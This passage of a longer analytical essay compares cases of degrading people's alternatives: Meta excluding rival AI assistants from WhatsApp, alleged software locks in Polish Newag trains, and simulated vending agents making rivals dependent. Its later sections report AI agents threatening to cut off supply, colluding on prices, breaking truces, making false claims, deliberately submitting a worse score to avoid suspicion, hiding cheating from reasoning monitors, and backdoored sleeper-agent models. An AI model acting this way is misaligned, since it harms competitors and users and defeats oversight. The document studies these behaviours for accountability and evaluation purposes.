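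The original test is harder for Meta to pass, because charging rivals was an obvious alternative. A fee that covered the cost of each message would have dealt with the strain, or at least paid for more capacity, and a slightly higher fee would have made a profit. Meta already charges this way in Brazil, but it does not offer the same paid access in countries where no law requires it. If the Brazilian fee exceeds the cost of carrying the messages, Meta is turning down profit wherever a rival would pay that fee. That makes sense if Meta expects to gain more from keeping rivals out.

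Meta may have had other reasons for refusing to sell access elsewhere. The fee might not cover its costs, in which case refusing would save money. Competition commissioner Teresa Ribera said that the fee Meta charged in Europe was too high for competitors to sustain, but it could still have been below Meta's costs. Meta might also worry that if it sold access voluntarily in more countries, regulators there would treat any later withdrawal as an abuse, as the Commission did. The refusal is therefore evidence, but not proof, that Meta wanted its rivals off WhatsApp.

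The test is also harder to apply to an app inside a larger market, because Ordover and Willig were writing about rivals that go out of business. OpenAI lost one route to its users but remained one of Meta's strongest competitors. The calculation should therefore exclude what Meta gains when people who would have messaged ChatGPT on WhatsApp use Meta AI instead, whether or not any rival closes.

### How deliberate the exclusion was

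The cause is easier to establish than in the earlier cases. Companies withdrew their assistants from WhatsApp because Meta changed the terms, not because people had drifted away or the assistants had become worse. How much users lost is less clear. People with ChatGPT's own app could keep using it, so their fallback became a little less convenient. The loss may have been greater for people who had only used an assistant through WhatsApp, or whose mobile plans included WhatsApp but charged for data on other services. Lesser-known assistants also had more to lose, since people who might never have looked for them could come across them on WhatsApp.

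Meta stood to gain from each person who switched to Meta AI. Because the product is free, people might bargain over how Meta uses their conversations and how much advertising they see. PPC Land's *Italy opens antitrust probe into Meta over WhatsApp AI chatbot exclusion* notes that Meta planned to use conversations with its AI to target advertising from 16 December 2025, after the ban was announced but before it took full effect. Conversations on WhatsApp would stay separate unless the user had linked their WhatsApp account to their other Meta accounts. A user who dislikes this can object more effectively if another assistant is available in the same contact list. No published figures show how many people moved to Meta AI because of the ban, so the size of Meta's gain is unknown.

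Meta meant to remove the assistants from WhatsApp, since its terms did so explicitly, but its reason for doing so is uncertain. If Meta chose the terms because they would leave users with worse alternatives to Meta AI, this was deliberate degradation. If it wanted only to reduce the load on its systems, the loss of those alternatives was a foreseen side effect. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), Ribera said that Meta had given "no convincing justification" and seemed to expect to use WhatsApp's reach to shut out rivals. She was presenting an order that her own institution had just issued, based on a provisional decision.

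Even so, the evidence suggests deliberate degradation. The terms exclude general-purpose assistants but allow other companies' bots, regardless of how many messages either sends. Meta tolerated the assistants from 2023 and excluded them in the same year that it built its own into WhatsApp. It still refuses them in most of the world, even though it has a system for charging them. Each of these facts has an innocent explanation, but the explanations differ, and it would be something of a coincidence if all of them were true. Internal documents could show which considerations mattered to Meta's managers, as they did in the Microsoft case, but none has become public.

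The Commission can reach a final decision without settling the question of intent, because European law requires proof of dominance but not of intent. If a small messaging service had adopted the same terms, even with the worst motives, Article 102 would not have applied, and its users would have had to rely on other areas of law.

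## Polish trains that stopped after independent repair

According to a group of security researchers, software in the Polish train maker Newag's Impuls trains kept them from moving after independent workshops had serviced them, and the stoppages looked like ordinary breakdowns. The alleged cause would have been much harder to discover than the reason rival chatbots were removed from WhatsApp, which Meta had set out in published terms. Newag denies the allegation, and no court appears to have ruled on it. The trains ran conventional software, which people can read line by line, so the evidence is easier to follow than it would be for an AI system.

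In 2017 Newag delivered 11 Impuls trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, the regional railway of Lower Silesia. In June 2021 the railway invited bids for a major overhaul of all 11, according to Newag's white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025), which sets out the company's case. Newag and two other companies bid, and the railway chose one of the others, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), on price alone. SPS had 60 working days to overhaul each train. Independent workshops were the railway's fallback because they allowed it to turn down Newag's price.

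Seven months after signing the contract, SPS had still not got the trains running. Two stood in workshops and would not start. RAILTARGET, a railway news site, reports that when SPS tried to tow one of them away with a third, working train, the third train stopped too. Another Impuls stopped in similar circumstances at a workshop in Szczecin. More than half of the trains were soon out of service, and the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. Newag attributed the stoppages to a "safety system", which the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention.

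SPS faced penalties of several thousand złotys a day, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers. They had a week, after which the railway planned to send the trains back to Newag for more expensive servicing, according to Gizmodo's *How a Group of Train Hackers Exposed a Right-to-Repair Nightmare*.

### What Dragon Sector reported

The researchers copied the software from the trains' onboard computers and decompiled it, turning the machine code into a form people can read. They then compared the software from working and blocked trains. They reported finding code that checked for certain conditions and, when a train met one, changed a few values in the computer's memory so that the throttle no longer worked. They found such locks in 24 of the 30 Newag trains they analysed, with conditions that varied between trains.

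*Newag admits* (Woźniak) describes the conditions based on dates, location and time standing idle, and *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) adds one based on distance. The table also shows how a train could have met each condition without visiting an independent workshop.

| Alleged condition | Why a train at an independent workshop would meet it | How else a train could meet it |
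|---|---|---|
| Its GPS position is in an area covering a competing workshop | It is there for the overhaul | By passing through or parking in the area |
| It has stood still for 10 days (Gizmodo) or 21 days (Woźniak) | An overhaul takes weeks | By standing unused anywhere |
| It has travelled a million kilometres | Major overhauls fall due at about this distance | By reaching that distance in normal service |
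| The date falls in a set period | A workshop had planned to service the train then | By being anywhere on those dates |

The date condition applied to train 31WE-015. The train locked from 21 November to 1 December and again from 21 December to 1 January. Woźniak points out that an independent workshop had planned to service it in November 2021.

Dragon Sector could unlock most of the trains by changing the stored values back. The researchers did not alter the program itself, because the trains would then have needed new safety certificates. The lock on 31WE-015 depended on the date rather than a stored value, so they left that train as it was. The other trains ran again, which is good evidence that the researchers had understood the code.

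Others have partly confirmed Dragon Sector's findings. Poland's national computer emergency team judged the technical reports credible and the methods standard for the field, according to Olszewski (2025), a deputy minister for digital affairs. The Warsaw operator SKM told Gizmodo that it had recorded one case matching Dragon Sector's description. A manager at another railway, Koleje Mazowieckie, told a parliamentary meeting that the company ran 23 types of vehicle and had seen the problem only with these trains.

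### Newag's answer

Newag (2023) said its software was clean and that it had never added anything designed to cause failures. It said SPS could not do the work and invented a conspiracy theory to avoid the penalties. Newag also suggested that a competitor might have tampered with the software. The trains had been with other companies for six years, it said, and anyone with physical access could have copied, changed and reloaded the program. Newag said it could not have changed the onboard computers remotely because they had no network connection. It also argued that no one can tell from code alone who wrote it.

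The white paper adds that SPS took on the overhaul without the software, documents and licence it needed. In April 2022 SPS asked Newag for a quote to start one of the trains. Newag examined the train's recorder data, concluded that someone had interfered with its systems, and asked SPS to send the train to its works in Nowy Sącz. SPS denied any interference and asked Newag to send staff instead, because SPS wanted a court expert to inspect the train where it stood. Newag also accuses SPS of fitting unsuitable wheels and brake discs to trains in the past, and says a court confirmed the complaint about the discs.

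Newag says it had no motive, because servicing brings in only about 5% of its revenue and unreliable trains would put off buyers. Gizmodo found that "repairs and modernizations" made up nearly 20% of revenue in the first nine months of 2022 and roughly 60% in 2023, but Newag replied that this category covers far more than servicing. Even 5% of revenue may be worth protecting, and the argument about reputation assumes that a railway would blame the train for a breakdown. If it blamed the workshop instead, the breakdown could even help Newag win the next overhaul.

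Newag is right that the code does not show who wrote it. But its suggestion that the researchers or SPS introduced the faults is now harder to defend. Woźniak reports that Newag states in its own lawsuit that Dragon Sector's work did not involve installing modified software. Someone else could have installed it earlier, but would have needed access to several operators' trains. A competing workshop would also have had little reason to add code that stopped trains on its own premises.

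Woźniak, who openly sides with the researchers, also reports that the driver's display showed a copyright warning, apparently when a train moved after more than 21 days at a standstill. The display ran on a separate system from the main computer, but the lock in the main computer used the same period. Newag cited the warning as proof that the researchers knew they were breaking the law. When Woźniak asked what triggered it, the company replied that it did not know because it had not written the warning. This leaves open the possibility that a supplier or another third party wrote both the warning and the lock.

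### The lawsuits and investigations

Newag has sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector twice. In Warsaw, it is seeking more than 6.4 million złotys for alleged copyright infringement and unfair competition, and in Gdańsk, more than 5.1 million for alleged damage to its reputation, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (March 2026). The Warsaw hearings began in August 2024, and the judge refused Newag's request to hold them in private. Krechetov and Savenkova reported that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and for losses from the idle trains.

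The Warsaw case partly concerns whether the researchers were allowed to look at the code. In Top System, the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors in it, including by disabling a function that stops it working properly. Newag argues that the ruling does not apply because Dragon Sector changed only a stored value and so corrected no error, and because neither SPS nor the railway was a lawful holder of the software. Woźniak replies that nobody could have known which value to change without first reading the program. If Newag wins on this point, workshops will find it riskier to check whether a breakdown is genuine.

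The Polish competition authority opened an inquiry on 6 December 2023, shortly after the news site Onet published the allegations. According to Grabiec (2024), then head of the prime minister's office, the authority has sent more than 50 requests for information and is considering a possible abuse of market dominance. The inquiry concerns the market in general and does not name Newag as a party. Newag says the authority reviewed a complaint from SPS in 2022 and declined to act, treating it as a private dispute about access to software.

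Prosecutors in Kraków are investigating whether someone misled the users of several dozen Newag trains, causing them financial loss. The possible offences include fraud, according to Bilewicz (2024), then acting national prosecutor. Myrcha (2025), a deputy justice minister, wrote that one of the main aims was to identify whoever had introduced the mechanisms that restricted the trains. The prosecutors planned to ask a scientific institution how Newag's trains were built and how software was installed on them. The evidence did not then justify treating the case as public endangerment. The rail regulator had found no breach of safety requirements, and the stoppages reported to it had all happened during maintenance.

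By late 2026 neither the prosecutors nor the competition authority seems to have announced a result. In May 2026 Newag said that an independent expert it had hired had audited the Impuls software and had not found the alleged mechanisms, according to wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*. The company was also asking parliament to lift the immunity of Paulina Matysiak, a member who had repeated the allegations, so that it could take her to court. An audit can settle the matter only if it covers the software from the trains that stopped, because a clean copy in Newag's archive would not show what was running on them.

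Newag has offered operators a free licence for the control software, which they may pass on to workshops. Rollingstock World's *Newag to make control system licence for Impuls trains open source* explains that this would let operators restore the version their trains had when purchased. Newag gives safety as the reason for the offer. Restoring that version would remove any later tampering, but not a lock already present at delivery.

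### Why sabotage can look like incompetence

The railway could see only that SPS could not start the trains, which would also have happened if SPS had botched the overhaul. If the allegations are true, the lock damaged the railway's fallback both by keeping the trains out of service and by making independent repair look unreliable. A railway that blamed SPS might send its next overhaul to Newag and never find out that SPS had done the work properly.

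Suppose a manager starts out thinking that incompetence is 20 times as likely as a hidden lock. A train that won't start after an overhaul is about equally likely under either explanation, so it should barely change those odds. Ten more failures at the same workshop would add very little, since a workshop that makes a mistake once may make it every time. A similar failure at a second workshop is more informative. If a hidden lock would almost certainly cause it, and an unrelated workshop had a one in ten chance of botching the job in the same way, the odds fall from 20:1 to about 2:1.

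Finding a rival workshop's coordinates in the program would change the odds far more, because incompetence at SPS would not put them there. The idle-time condition is weaker evidence. A manufacturer might want a train checked after a long period standing still, although one would expect its manual to mention this. Coordinates that cover competing workshops are much harder to explain as a safety measure, because they single out the customer's alternative. (They still don't show who added them.)

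The railway could end its difficulties by sending the trains back to Newag, but SPS was losing money every day and had its reputation to defend. SPS therefore had a reason to pay someone to look inside the computers, whereas Siemens kept paying its contractor to repair the spreadsheets he had sabotaged. SPS also had a reason to want a particular answer, which makes the emergency team's separate assessment valuable.

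### Which checks work on a neural network

A trained neural network stores what it has learned as billions of numbers. It has no line of code naming a competitor's workshop, but it can behave as if it did. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior.

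Reading the program therefore helps less, but it is still worth doing because an AI product usually includes ordinary software and written instructions around the network, and either could contain a rule against a competitor. Researchers can also look for patterns inside the network that accompany a failure and change them to see whether the failure stops, much as Dragon Sector changed the stored values. This is far less certain than reading a list of coordinates. Some systems write out their reasoning before they act, which may offer another clue.

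Comparing copies is also harder. Dragon Sector could compare trains that worked with trains that didn't. Customers of an AI provider often use the same network, so there may be no unaffected copy. Further training can change nearly all of a network's numbers from one version to the next, and most of those changes will be unrelated to the fault. SPS had the trains in its workshop, but an AI provider's customers usually can't copy the network because it runs on the provider's computers.

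Checking whether failures are tied to the use of an alternative is the method that carries over best from the train case. Suppose Ana suspects that her AI bookkeeping system damages her files when she tries to leave. She could request the same export 2,000 times, saying half the time that she wants a backup and half the time that she is moving to a competitor. If 20 of the backups and 90 of the files for the competitor come out damaged, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. She would need to use the same file format throughout, because the system might be bad at a format it had rarely seen in training.

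Such a test can miss a condition that nobody thinks to try. The alleged date lock on 31WE-015 was active for about 21 days a year, so a test on a random day would have roughly a 6% chance of catching it. Dragon Sector found it by reading the code. A neural network might also respond to a combination of wording, date and customer that no tester would guess, or behave differently when a request looks like a test.

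A positive result would also be weaker evidence of intent than it would be for a train. Nobody writes a competitor's coordinates into a program by accident, so whoever put them there presumably knew their purpose. But a network could learn to damage Ana's exports simply because its training rewarded it when customers stayed. To find out whether anyone intended the damage, investigators would need to know how the provider trained the system, what its tests showed and how the provider responded to the results.

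## AI agents that make competitors dependent

AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have also tried to exploit a competitor's dependence on them, though the cases recorded so far come from simulations. A few agents running simulated businesses sold goods to a competitor and then used that supply, or planned to use it, to dictate the competitor's prices. Their instructions told them to make money but did not suggest this tactic.

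Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models behave in business, built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs one vending machine for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version includes late deliveries and suppliers that work against the agent. A competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents (usually four) at the same location, where they share one pool of customers.

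Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) describe the rules of the Arena in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. Each agent is scored on its own profit. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate, and goes out of business after ten days in a row without paying. It sets its own prices, can see its rivals' prices and stock, and buys from outside suppliers. Agents can also email one another and transfer money or goods.

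Outside suppliers give an agent that runs short of stock an alternative to buying from the rival next door. This fallback is unreliable. Futurism notes that suppliers can go out of business, which forces agents to keep a second source. In an earlier test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sold KitKats and Snickers to desperate competitors at a considerable markup. It exploited their weak fallback but had not caused the weakness.

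### A threat, a plan and an offer

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, went further by turning a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and then threatening to cut off its supply to dictate its prices. This account comes from the web page *Andon Labs*, which summarises part of Anthropic's system card for the model (a company's report on its tests of a new model). The summary leaves open whether the competitor gave in and how quickly it could have found another supplier. Andon Labs tested only early versions, and Anthropic expected the final one to behave at least somewhat better.

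Claude Fable 5 followed in June 2026. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the model's written reasoning about a competitor whose prices it planned to dictate. The model reasoned that it could profit while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs published its results for Claude Opus 5 at the end of July. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a TechCrunch report, says the model began selling wholesale on its own initiative and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. A competitor that accepted could not have counted on the arrangement lasting. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 abandoned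 one agreement with Kimi K3 and did not disclose this for a week.

An agent that supplies a competitor can gain power over the competitor's prices. Suppose a rival's machine earns $30 a day and the agent stops supplying it. If the rival has another supplier who can deliver the next day, it loses $30. If it has stopped ordering elsewhere and needs five days to find a supplier and receive a delivery, it loses $150, so it would do better to accept any price change the agent demands that costs less than that. The agent need not interfere with other suppliers to create this dependence. Selling on good terms for a few months may be enough, because a rival with a convenient source has little reason to maintain another. To an observer, this would look like ordinary wholesale trade followed by incidental erosion.

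The episodes are weak evidence of what AI agents would do outside a simulation. In the Mythos Preview test, the instructions included a warning that only the most profitable agents would survive the year and the rest would be shut down, an unusually strong push towards profit. Fable 5 sometimes took into account that nothing was real, and once reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customers were part of the simulation. People playing Monopoly deliberately bankrupt friends whom they would never bankrupt in real life. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues, in TechFeed's summary, that nobody has established whether AI models separate games from reality in the same way.

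Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 had more favourable results. Its *System Card* (2026) reports no new concerning alignment properties, and TechFeed adds that Anthropic found less deception in Opus 5 than in its other recent models. The results may not conflict, since a model that is honest in a standard audit can still act ruthlessly against competitors.

The victims were also competitors, not the people the models were working for. Ana's bookkeeping system is supposed to serve her, but hardly anyone expects one vending business to look after another's supply chain. A model that locks in a rival might never do the same to its own client. The evidence consists of one threat, one plan and one offer, all by Anthropic's models in tests by a single company, which presumably publicises the most striking behaviour.

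### What the agents wrote to one another

Li and colleagues looked for misconduct more systematically, in 2,583 emails that agents sent one another during 20 runs of the Arena. Thirteen models took part, and those named in the study, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, predate Fable 5 and Opus 5. The researchers counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or an attempt to coordinate the prices that customers pay. The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited such conduct.

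In one of the emails, Opus 4.6, trading as Charlie Downs, invited a rival to join other operators in charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The study put each email through three stages:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the email with the names of the models hidden and assigned it to a category. It classed the Charlie Downs email as explicit collusion.
2. Sonnet picked out claims that someone could check, for example about past payments, and an ordinary program compared them with the simulation's records. A materially false claim made the email misaligned, whatever Sonnet had decided before.
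3. Sonnet read the reasoning that the sender had written just before sending, without seeing the email itself, and judged what the sender was trying to do. Charlie Downs had written that it would contact the rival about pricing.

This method classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, and every run contained some. About 65% of the misaligned emails made false claims and about 21% involved collusion. When Li and colleagues repeated the process with other judges, they got 11.5% with a Google model and 10.4% with an OpenAI model. All of these figures may be too low, because at the first stage each judge caught only four of the seven emails that a researcher had labelled as misaligned in a sample of 50.

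When an agent's stock was in the lowest quarter for its run, the odds that it would send a misaligned email were 58% higher, enough to raise a rate of 12% to roughly 18%. The link was weaker with the other two models as judges and could have been due to chance. In an exploratory breakdown, the link appeared for manipulation but not for false claims. If that is right, the pressure came more from agents that needed supplies than from agents that had them to sell, the reverse of what happened in the Mythos Preview episode.

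Li and colleagues found no sign that strong models target weak ones, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. They ranked twelve of the models by how much profit each made when running a machine alone. The gap in rank between sender and receiver had no detectable effect on whether an email was misaligned, and stronger models did not misbehave more often overall. With the OpenAI model as judge, the data were compatible with a capability gap doing anything from cutting the odds of a misaligned email by about two fifths to multiplying them by two and a half.

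It also measured messages, not damage to anyone's fallback. Li and colleagues treated a sale of stock between rivals as neutral at any price, unless it came with deception, pressure, a threat or price coordination. An agent could supply a rival fairly for six months, until the rival had no other source, and they would have recorded no misconduct until its first threat. Their codebook's forms of manipulation include sending a competitor to expensive suppliers while keeping the good ones secret, which is closer to degrading a fallback, but they do not count it separately. In the same email that proposed fixing prices, Charlie Downs offered to share its supplier contacts, which would have improved the rival's fallback.

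Agents kept 33 of the 58 promises of goods or money that they made in misaligned emails, compared with about 147 of the 467 they made in neutral ones, so the misaligned promises were evidently not all empty. Dependence on one supplier would begin with deliveries like these, though a delivery that arrives as promised is not itself a harm.

### Selling for the margin or for the control

Making a rival dependent could be the purpose of selling to it or a side effect. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a way to separate the two in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Take something an agent did and one of its effects, and imagine that the agent had done something else but the effect had happened anyway. If the other course would then have been at least as good by the agent's own beliefs and preferences, the agent acted in order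 to bring the effect about. (The agent must also have preferred that effect to the others it thought possible.)

Someone who carries an umbrella intends to stay dry and merely expects it to make their bag heavier. They would leave it at home if they were certain to stay dry anyway, but not if they learned that their bag would be just as heavy without it.

Suppose a vending agent can either sell stock to a rival or refuse. If it sells, it earns a margin and gains control over the rival's prices, but it loses 40 because a well-stocked rival takes some of its customers. The table shows how much selling and refusing are each worth to the agent for three invented combinations of margin and control.

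| | Margin 30, control 50 | Margin 60, control 50 | Margin 60, control 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| Refusing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusing, if it had the control anyway | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Refusing, if it had the margin anyway | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Refusing, if it had both anyway | 80 | 110 | 90 |
| Selling, if control were impossible | −10 | 20 | 20 |
| Does it intend the control? | Yes | Yes, along with the margin | No |

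Assume an AI agent sells to a rival only if it gains more than 40 by doing so. If the margin is 30 and control over the rival is worth 50, the agent sells for the control, because it would refuse if it had the control anyway and gained only the margin. If the margin is 60 and control is worth 30, it sells for the money, because it would refuse if it had the margin anyway. The rival's dependence also benefits the agent in this second case, but isn't why it sells.

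The middle column is harder because the agent has two motives, each strong enough to make it sell. If it were guaranteed only the margin or only the control without selling, it would still sell to get the other. It would stop only if it were guaranteed both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look for the smallest set of effects whose guarantee would change the decision, and they count everything in that set as intended. Here the set contains both the margin and the control, so an agent can't excuse the control by pointing out that the sale was also profitable.

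A simpler check is to make control impossible and see whether the agent still sells. This identifies the agent with a margin of 30, which would stop because selling would lose it 10. It cannot distinguish between the other two, because both would keep selling for a gain of 20, though only one of them intends the control.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues develop the same idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) and use it to infer the intentions of language models from their behaviour. The comparison resembles the one that revealed an incentive in Ana's bookkeeping system, but it concerns what the agent intended rather than what its reward favoured.

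Under this definition, the threat by Mythos Preview is the clearest case. An agent that carries out a threat to stop selling loses its margin, and it would have no reason to threaten a rival that was going to follow its prices anyway. The threat was therefore almost certainly aimed at control. This doesn't settle why the model made the earlier sales, which it might have begun for the margin before noticing the rival's dependence. Opus 5's discount also suggests an aim of control, because a seller that only wanted to sell more would tie the discount to the quantity bought, not to the buyer's retail prices. It is less clear that Opus 5 wanted anyone to become dependent, since a rival might follow its prices just to keep the discount. Fable 5 named both profit and dependence in one sentence, which would fit any column of the table.

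### Running the episode again

Nobody can look up the table's values for a real model, but a tester can restart a simulation, which is impossible with a train or a company. Andon Labs could go back to the day before Fable 5 formed its plan and run the following weeks a hundred times without changing anything. Repeated runs are necessary because a language model may make different choices from the same starting point.

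The testers could then run another hundred simulations in which Fable 5 receives the margin whether or not it sells. An agent that sold only for the money would usually stop, since selling would help a competitor and earn the agent nothing extra. If Fable 5 sold to the rival in 70 of the unchanged runs and still did so in 60 of these, it would have some other reason for selling. In a further hundred runs, the testers could keep paying the margin regardless and also give the rival a second supplier that it could not lose. If sales then fell to 10 in 100, Fable 5 had very probably been selling to make the rival dependent.

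Changing only one thing at a time is difficult. A rival with a second supplier might bargain harder, so the simulator would have to keep paying the same margin. Payments for goods that Fable 5 never sold might also make it more likely to detect that it was in a test. The result would apply only to that model in that situation. Still, the method needs no access to the network's internals, and unlike searching the trains' code for a workshop's coordinates, it does not depend on anyone having written the aim down. Nobody appears to have published such a test of the supply episodes.

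### How far to trust written reasoning

Reading what an agent wrote before it acted is much quicker. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School studied the same kind of simulation with Andon Labs. In Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), he says the agents' misconduct in withholding refunds and agreeing on prices "was not an accident". He thinks their reasoning can sometimes resemble *mens rea*, the criminal-law term for a guilty mind.

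Li and colleagues found much less evidence of intent. They had the agents' reasoning for 218 misaligned emails, and it confirmed that the sender meant to do what the email did in only 33 cases. All 33 were among the 87 emails that involved collusion, manipulation or threats, while the other 131 emails made false claims. This is compatible with Soltes's view, since he was talking about collusion and refunds, but it shows that evidence of intent depends heavily on the kind of misconduct. Many of the false claims were about payments that the agent could have looked up, and in 73% of those cases it had opened its bank records within the past simulated day. A person who did that would look like a liar, but the agents' reasoning shows no sign that they knew the claims were false.

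In 69 other emails, the text seemed innocent but the reasoning showed the sender knowingly misrepresenting something. When the Google and OpenAI models read the same reasoning, they found 91 and 131 such cases. Written reasoning can reveal an aim that the message hides, but readers disagree about what it reveals. The researchers also saw only the providers' summaries of the reasoning, so they may have missed some intentions. Sometimes there may be little reasoning to read. When Soltes and his co-author charged agents for the computing they used, some responded by ignoring refund requests without considering them.

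Even a model's complete reasoning may omit what influenced its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Those models are now old, but another 2025 finding, by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, is likely to stay relevant for longer because it concerns a training method. When they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to keep cheating without writing about it. A provider that trained its model not to mention dependence in its reasoning could end up with a model that still makes the provider's competitors dependent but no longer writes about doing so.

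Anthropic also checked whether Mythos Preview might hide information in its choice of words or punctuation. It trained two copies of the underlying model on 9,000 solved maths problems. One copy learned from reasoning written by an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and the other from paraphrases of that reasoning, which would have destroyed most hidden messages. The copies did about equally well, so the original wording probably contained little that a human reader would miss. But the test covered only mathematics, and Anthropic cautions that a model without a secret code may still not write down everything that matters.

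Mythos Preview could be frank about its aims in its reasoning. In one test, it found the correct answers, which it was not supposed to have, and used them to build an unfairly accurate solution. It then wrote that a nearly perfect score would look suspicious, and submitted a slightly worse solution. Nobody could have learned this from the submission alone. Such a passage is good evidence of a model's aim because the model has little to gain from inventing a discreditable motive, although it may be playing a role in what it believes is a game. The absence of such a passage is much weaker evidence that the model had no such aim.

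A reassuring passage can also mislead. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, "even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that it could pass off as "market stabilization". Andon Labs found that Fable 5 rationalised like this more than any other model it had tested. Similarly, the model in Williams and colleagues' experiments nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. To learn why Fable 5 sold to its rival, a tester would have to read the whole run, not just the sentence about a dependent relationship. That sentence still helps the tester choose which day to restart from and what to change.

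## Whether the two call for different accountability

Accountability could depend on the aim behind a loss or on the loss itself. A tester who restarts a simulation may find out why an AI agent made its competitor dependent, but the competitor is equally dependent whatever the reason. The table compares the six cases, and its third column covers gain from the loss of the fallback, not from the product as a whole.

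| Case | Cause | Who gained from the loss | Aim to cause it | Evidence | Remedy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, programmers and pilots | Less practice or attention after automation | Hardly anyone | None found | Good for short-term effects, disputed for doctors | Compulsory practice for US airline pilots, nothing established in medicine |
| Stack Overflow | Users moved to chatbots, and moderators put off newcomers | Perhaps the leading AI companies | None found | Good for the decline, uncertain for AI's share of it | Licensing deals that pay the company, not the volunteers |
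| Companion apps | Replies that discourage leaving | Providers, through longer use | Unknown | Good for single conversations, missing for long use | None that changes what providers reward |
| WhatsApp | Meta's new terms | Meta, by an unknown amount | Probable | Published terms, but no internal documents | Orders restoring access |
| Polish trains | Alleged locks in the software | Newag, if the allegations are true | Clear if the locks existed, but their author is unknown | Code analysis, partly confirmed, with no court ruling | Researchers reset the stored values |
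| Vending agents | Supply that a competitor came to need | The supplying agent | Clear in one threat | A few simulated episodes | None |

Intent is clearest in the vending simulation, where no real person lost anything. The trials with programmers and students measured real losses that nobody intended. None of the remedies that took effect depended on proof of intent. The European Commission acted under a law that does not require it, and Dragon Sector got the trains moving without knowing who had written the locks. Polish fraud investigators, who do have to look for intent, have apparently produced no result. Intent mattered most for David Tinley, who went to prison for damaging Siemens's spreadsheets on purpose.

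### Reasons to treat them differently

Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver on the way to rescue five people. The driver may pass by one other person who needs help, but may not run over someone trapped on the road, even though one person dies and five live in both cases. By the same reasoning, a provider that corrupts Ana's files harms her, while a provider that lets her forget how to keep books only fails to prevent harm.

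The second provider did more than drive past, because it sold Ana the system that ended her practice, though the loss also depended on her own decisions, month after month. In a 1975 article, James Rachels questioned whether the distinction matters at all. He described two men who each want a young cousin dead for an inheritance. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other comes in to do the same, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man behaved no better than the first. A provider that meant to lock in an office, and found that the office's staff had already forgotten how to work by hand, would resemble the second man. But both men want the boy dead, so the example doesn't settle how to judge a provider that never wanted anyone to forget how to work by hand.

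Another traditional distinction is between intending harm and foreseeing it. Suppose one bomber pilot kills civilians to frighten their government into surrender, and another bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the same number of civilians nearby will die. Many people judge the first pilot more harshly because his plan depends on the deaths, whereas the second would be glad if everyone escaped. A provider that rejects a design because it would keep Ana in practice resembles the first pilot, while one that merely knows a quick, silent system will leave some customers out of practice resembles the second.

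T. M. Scanlon argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that such examples tend to confuse judging a person with judging whether an act is permissible. We can learn a good deal about a person from their intentions, but whether the act is permissible usually depends on other things, such as how it will affect people. That seems right for decisions about products. A regulator deciding whether companies may sell a bookkeeping system has to consider thousands of customers, and the designers' private hopes don't change what happens to those customers. Scanlon's objection still allows a court to consider intention when deciding how severely to punish someone.

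Another practical argument for treating the two differently is that deliberate degradation is more likely to be repeated. If Siemens had found one logic bomb and removed it, Tinley would have had a reason to plant another. AccComp could retrain its accountants without anyone trying to undo the work. Deliberate degradation may therefore justify inspections or a ban on future contracts that would be excessive for a company whose customers got out of practice.

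With AI systems, though, the reward may be a better predictor of repetition than anyone's intentions. When Williams and colleagues stopped their model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, it began steering users away from booking. No one had intended either tactic. A regulator worried about repetition should examine what the provider rewards as well as its managers' memos.

The remaining argument for treating the two differently is that users chose the tool. Nobody agrees to sabotage, but people often give up a skill for something they want more, and few regret being unable to shoe a horse. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) rejects this defence in the extreme case. He imagines a very capable AI that acts in people's best interests but leaves them unable to run their own lives, like adults under a court-appointed guardian. He holds that no reward could adequately compensate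 for this. The claim is too strong for most lost skills, since an accountant who forgets the depreciation rules can still decide how to live.

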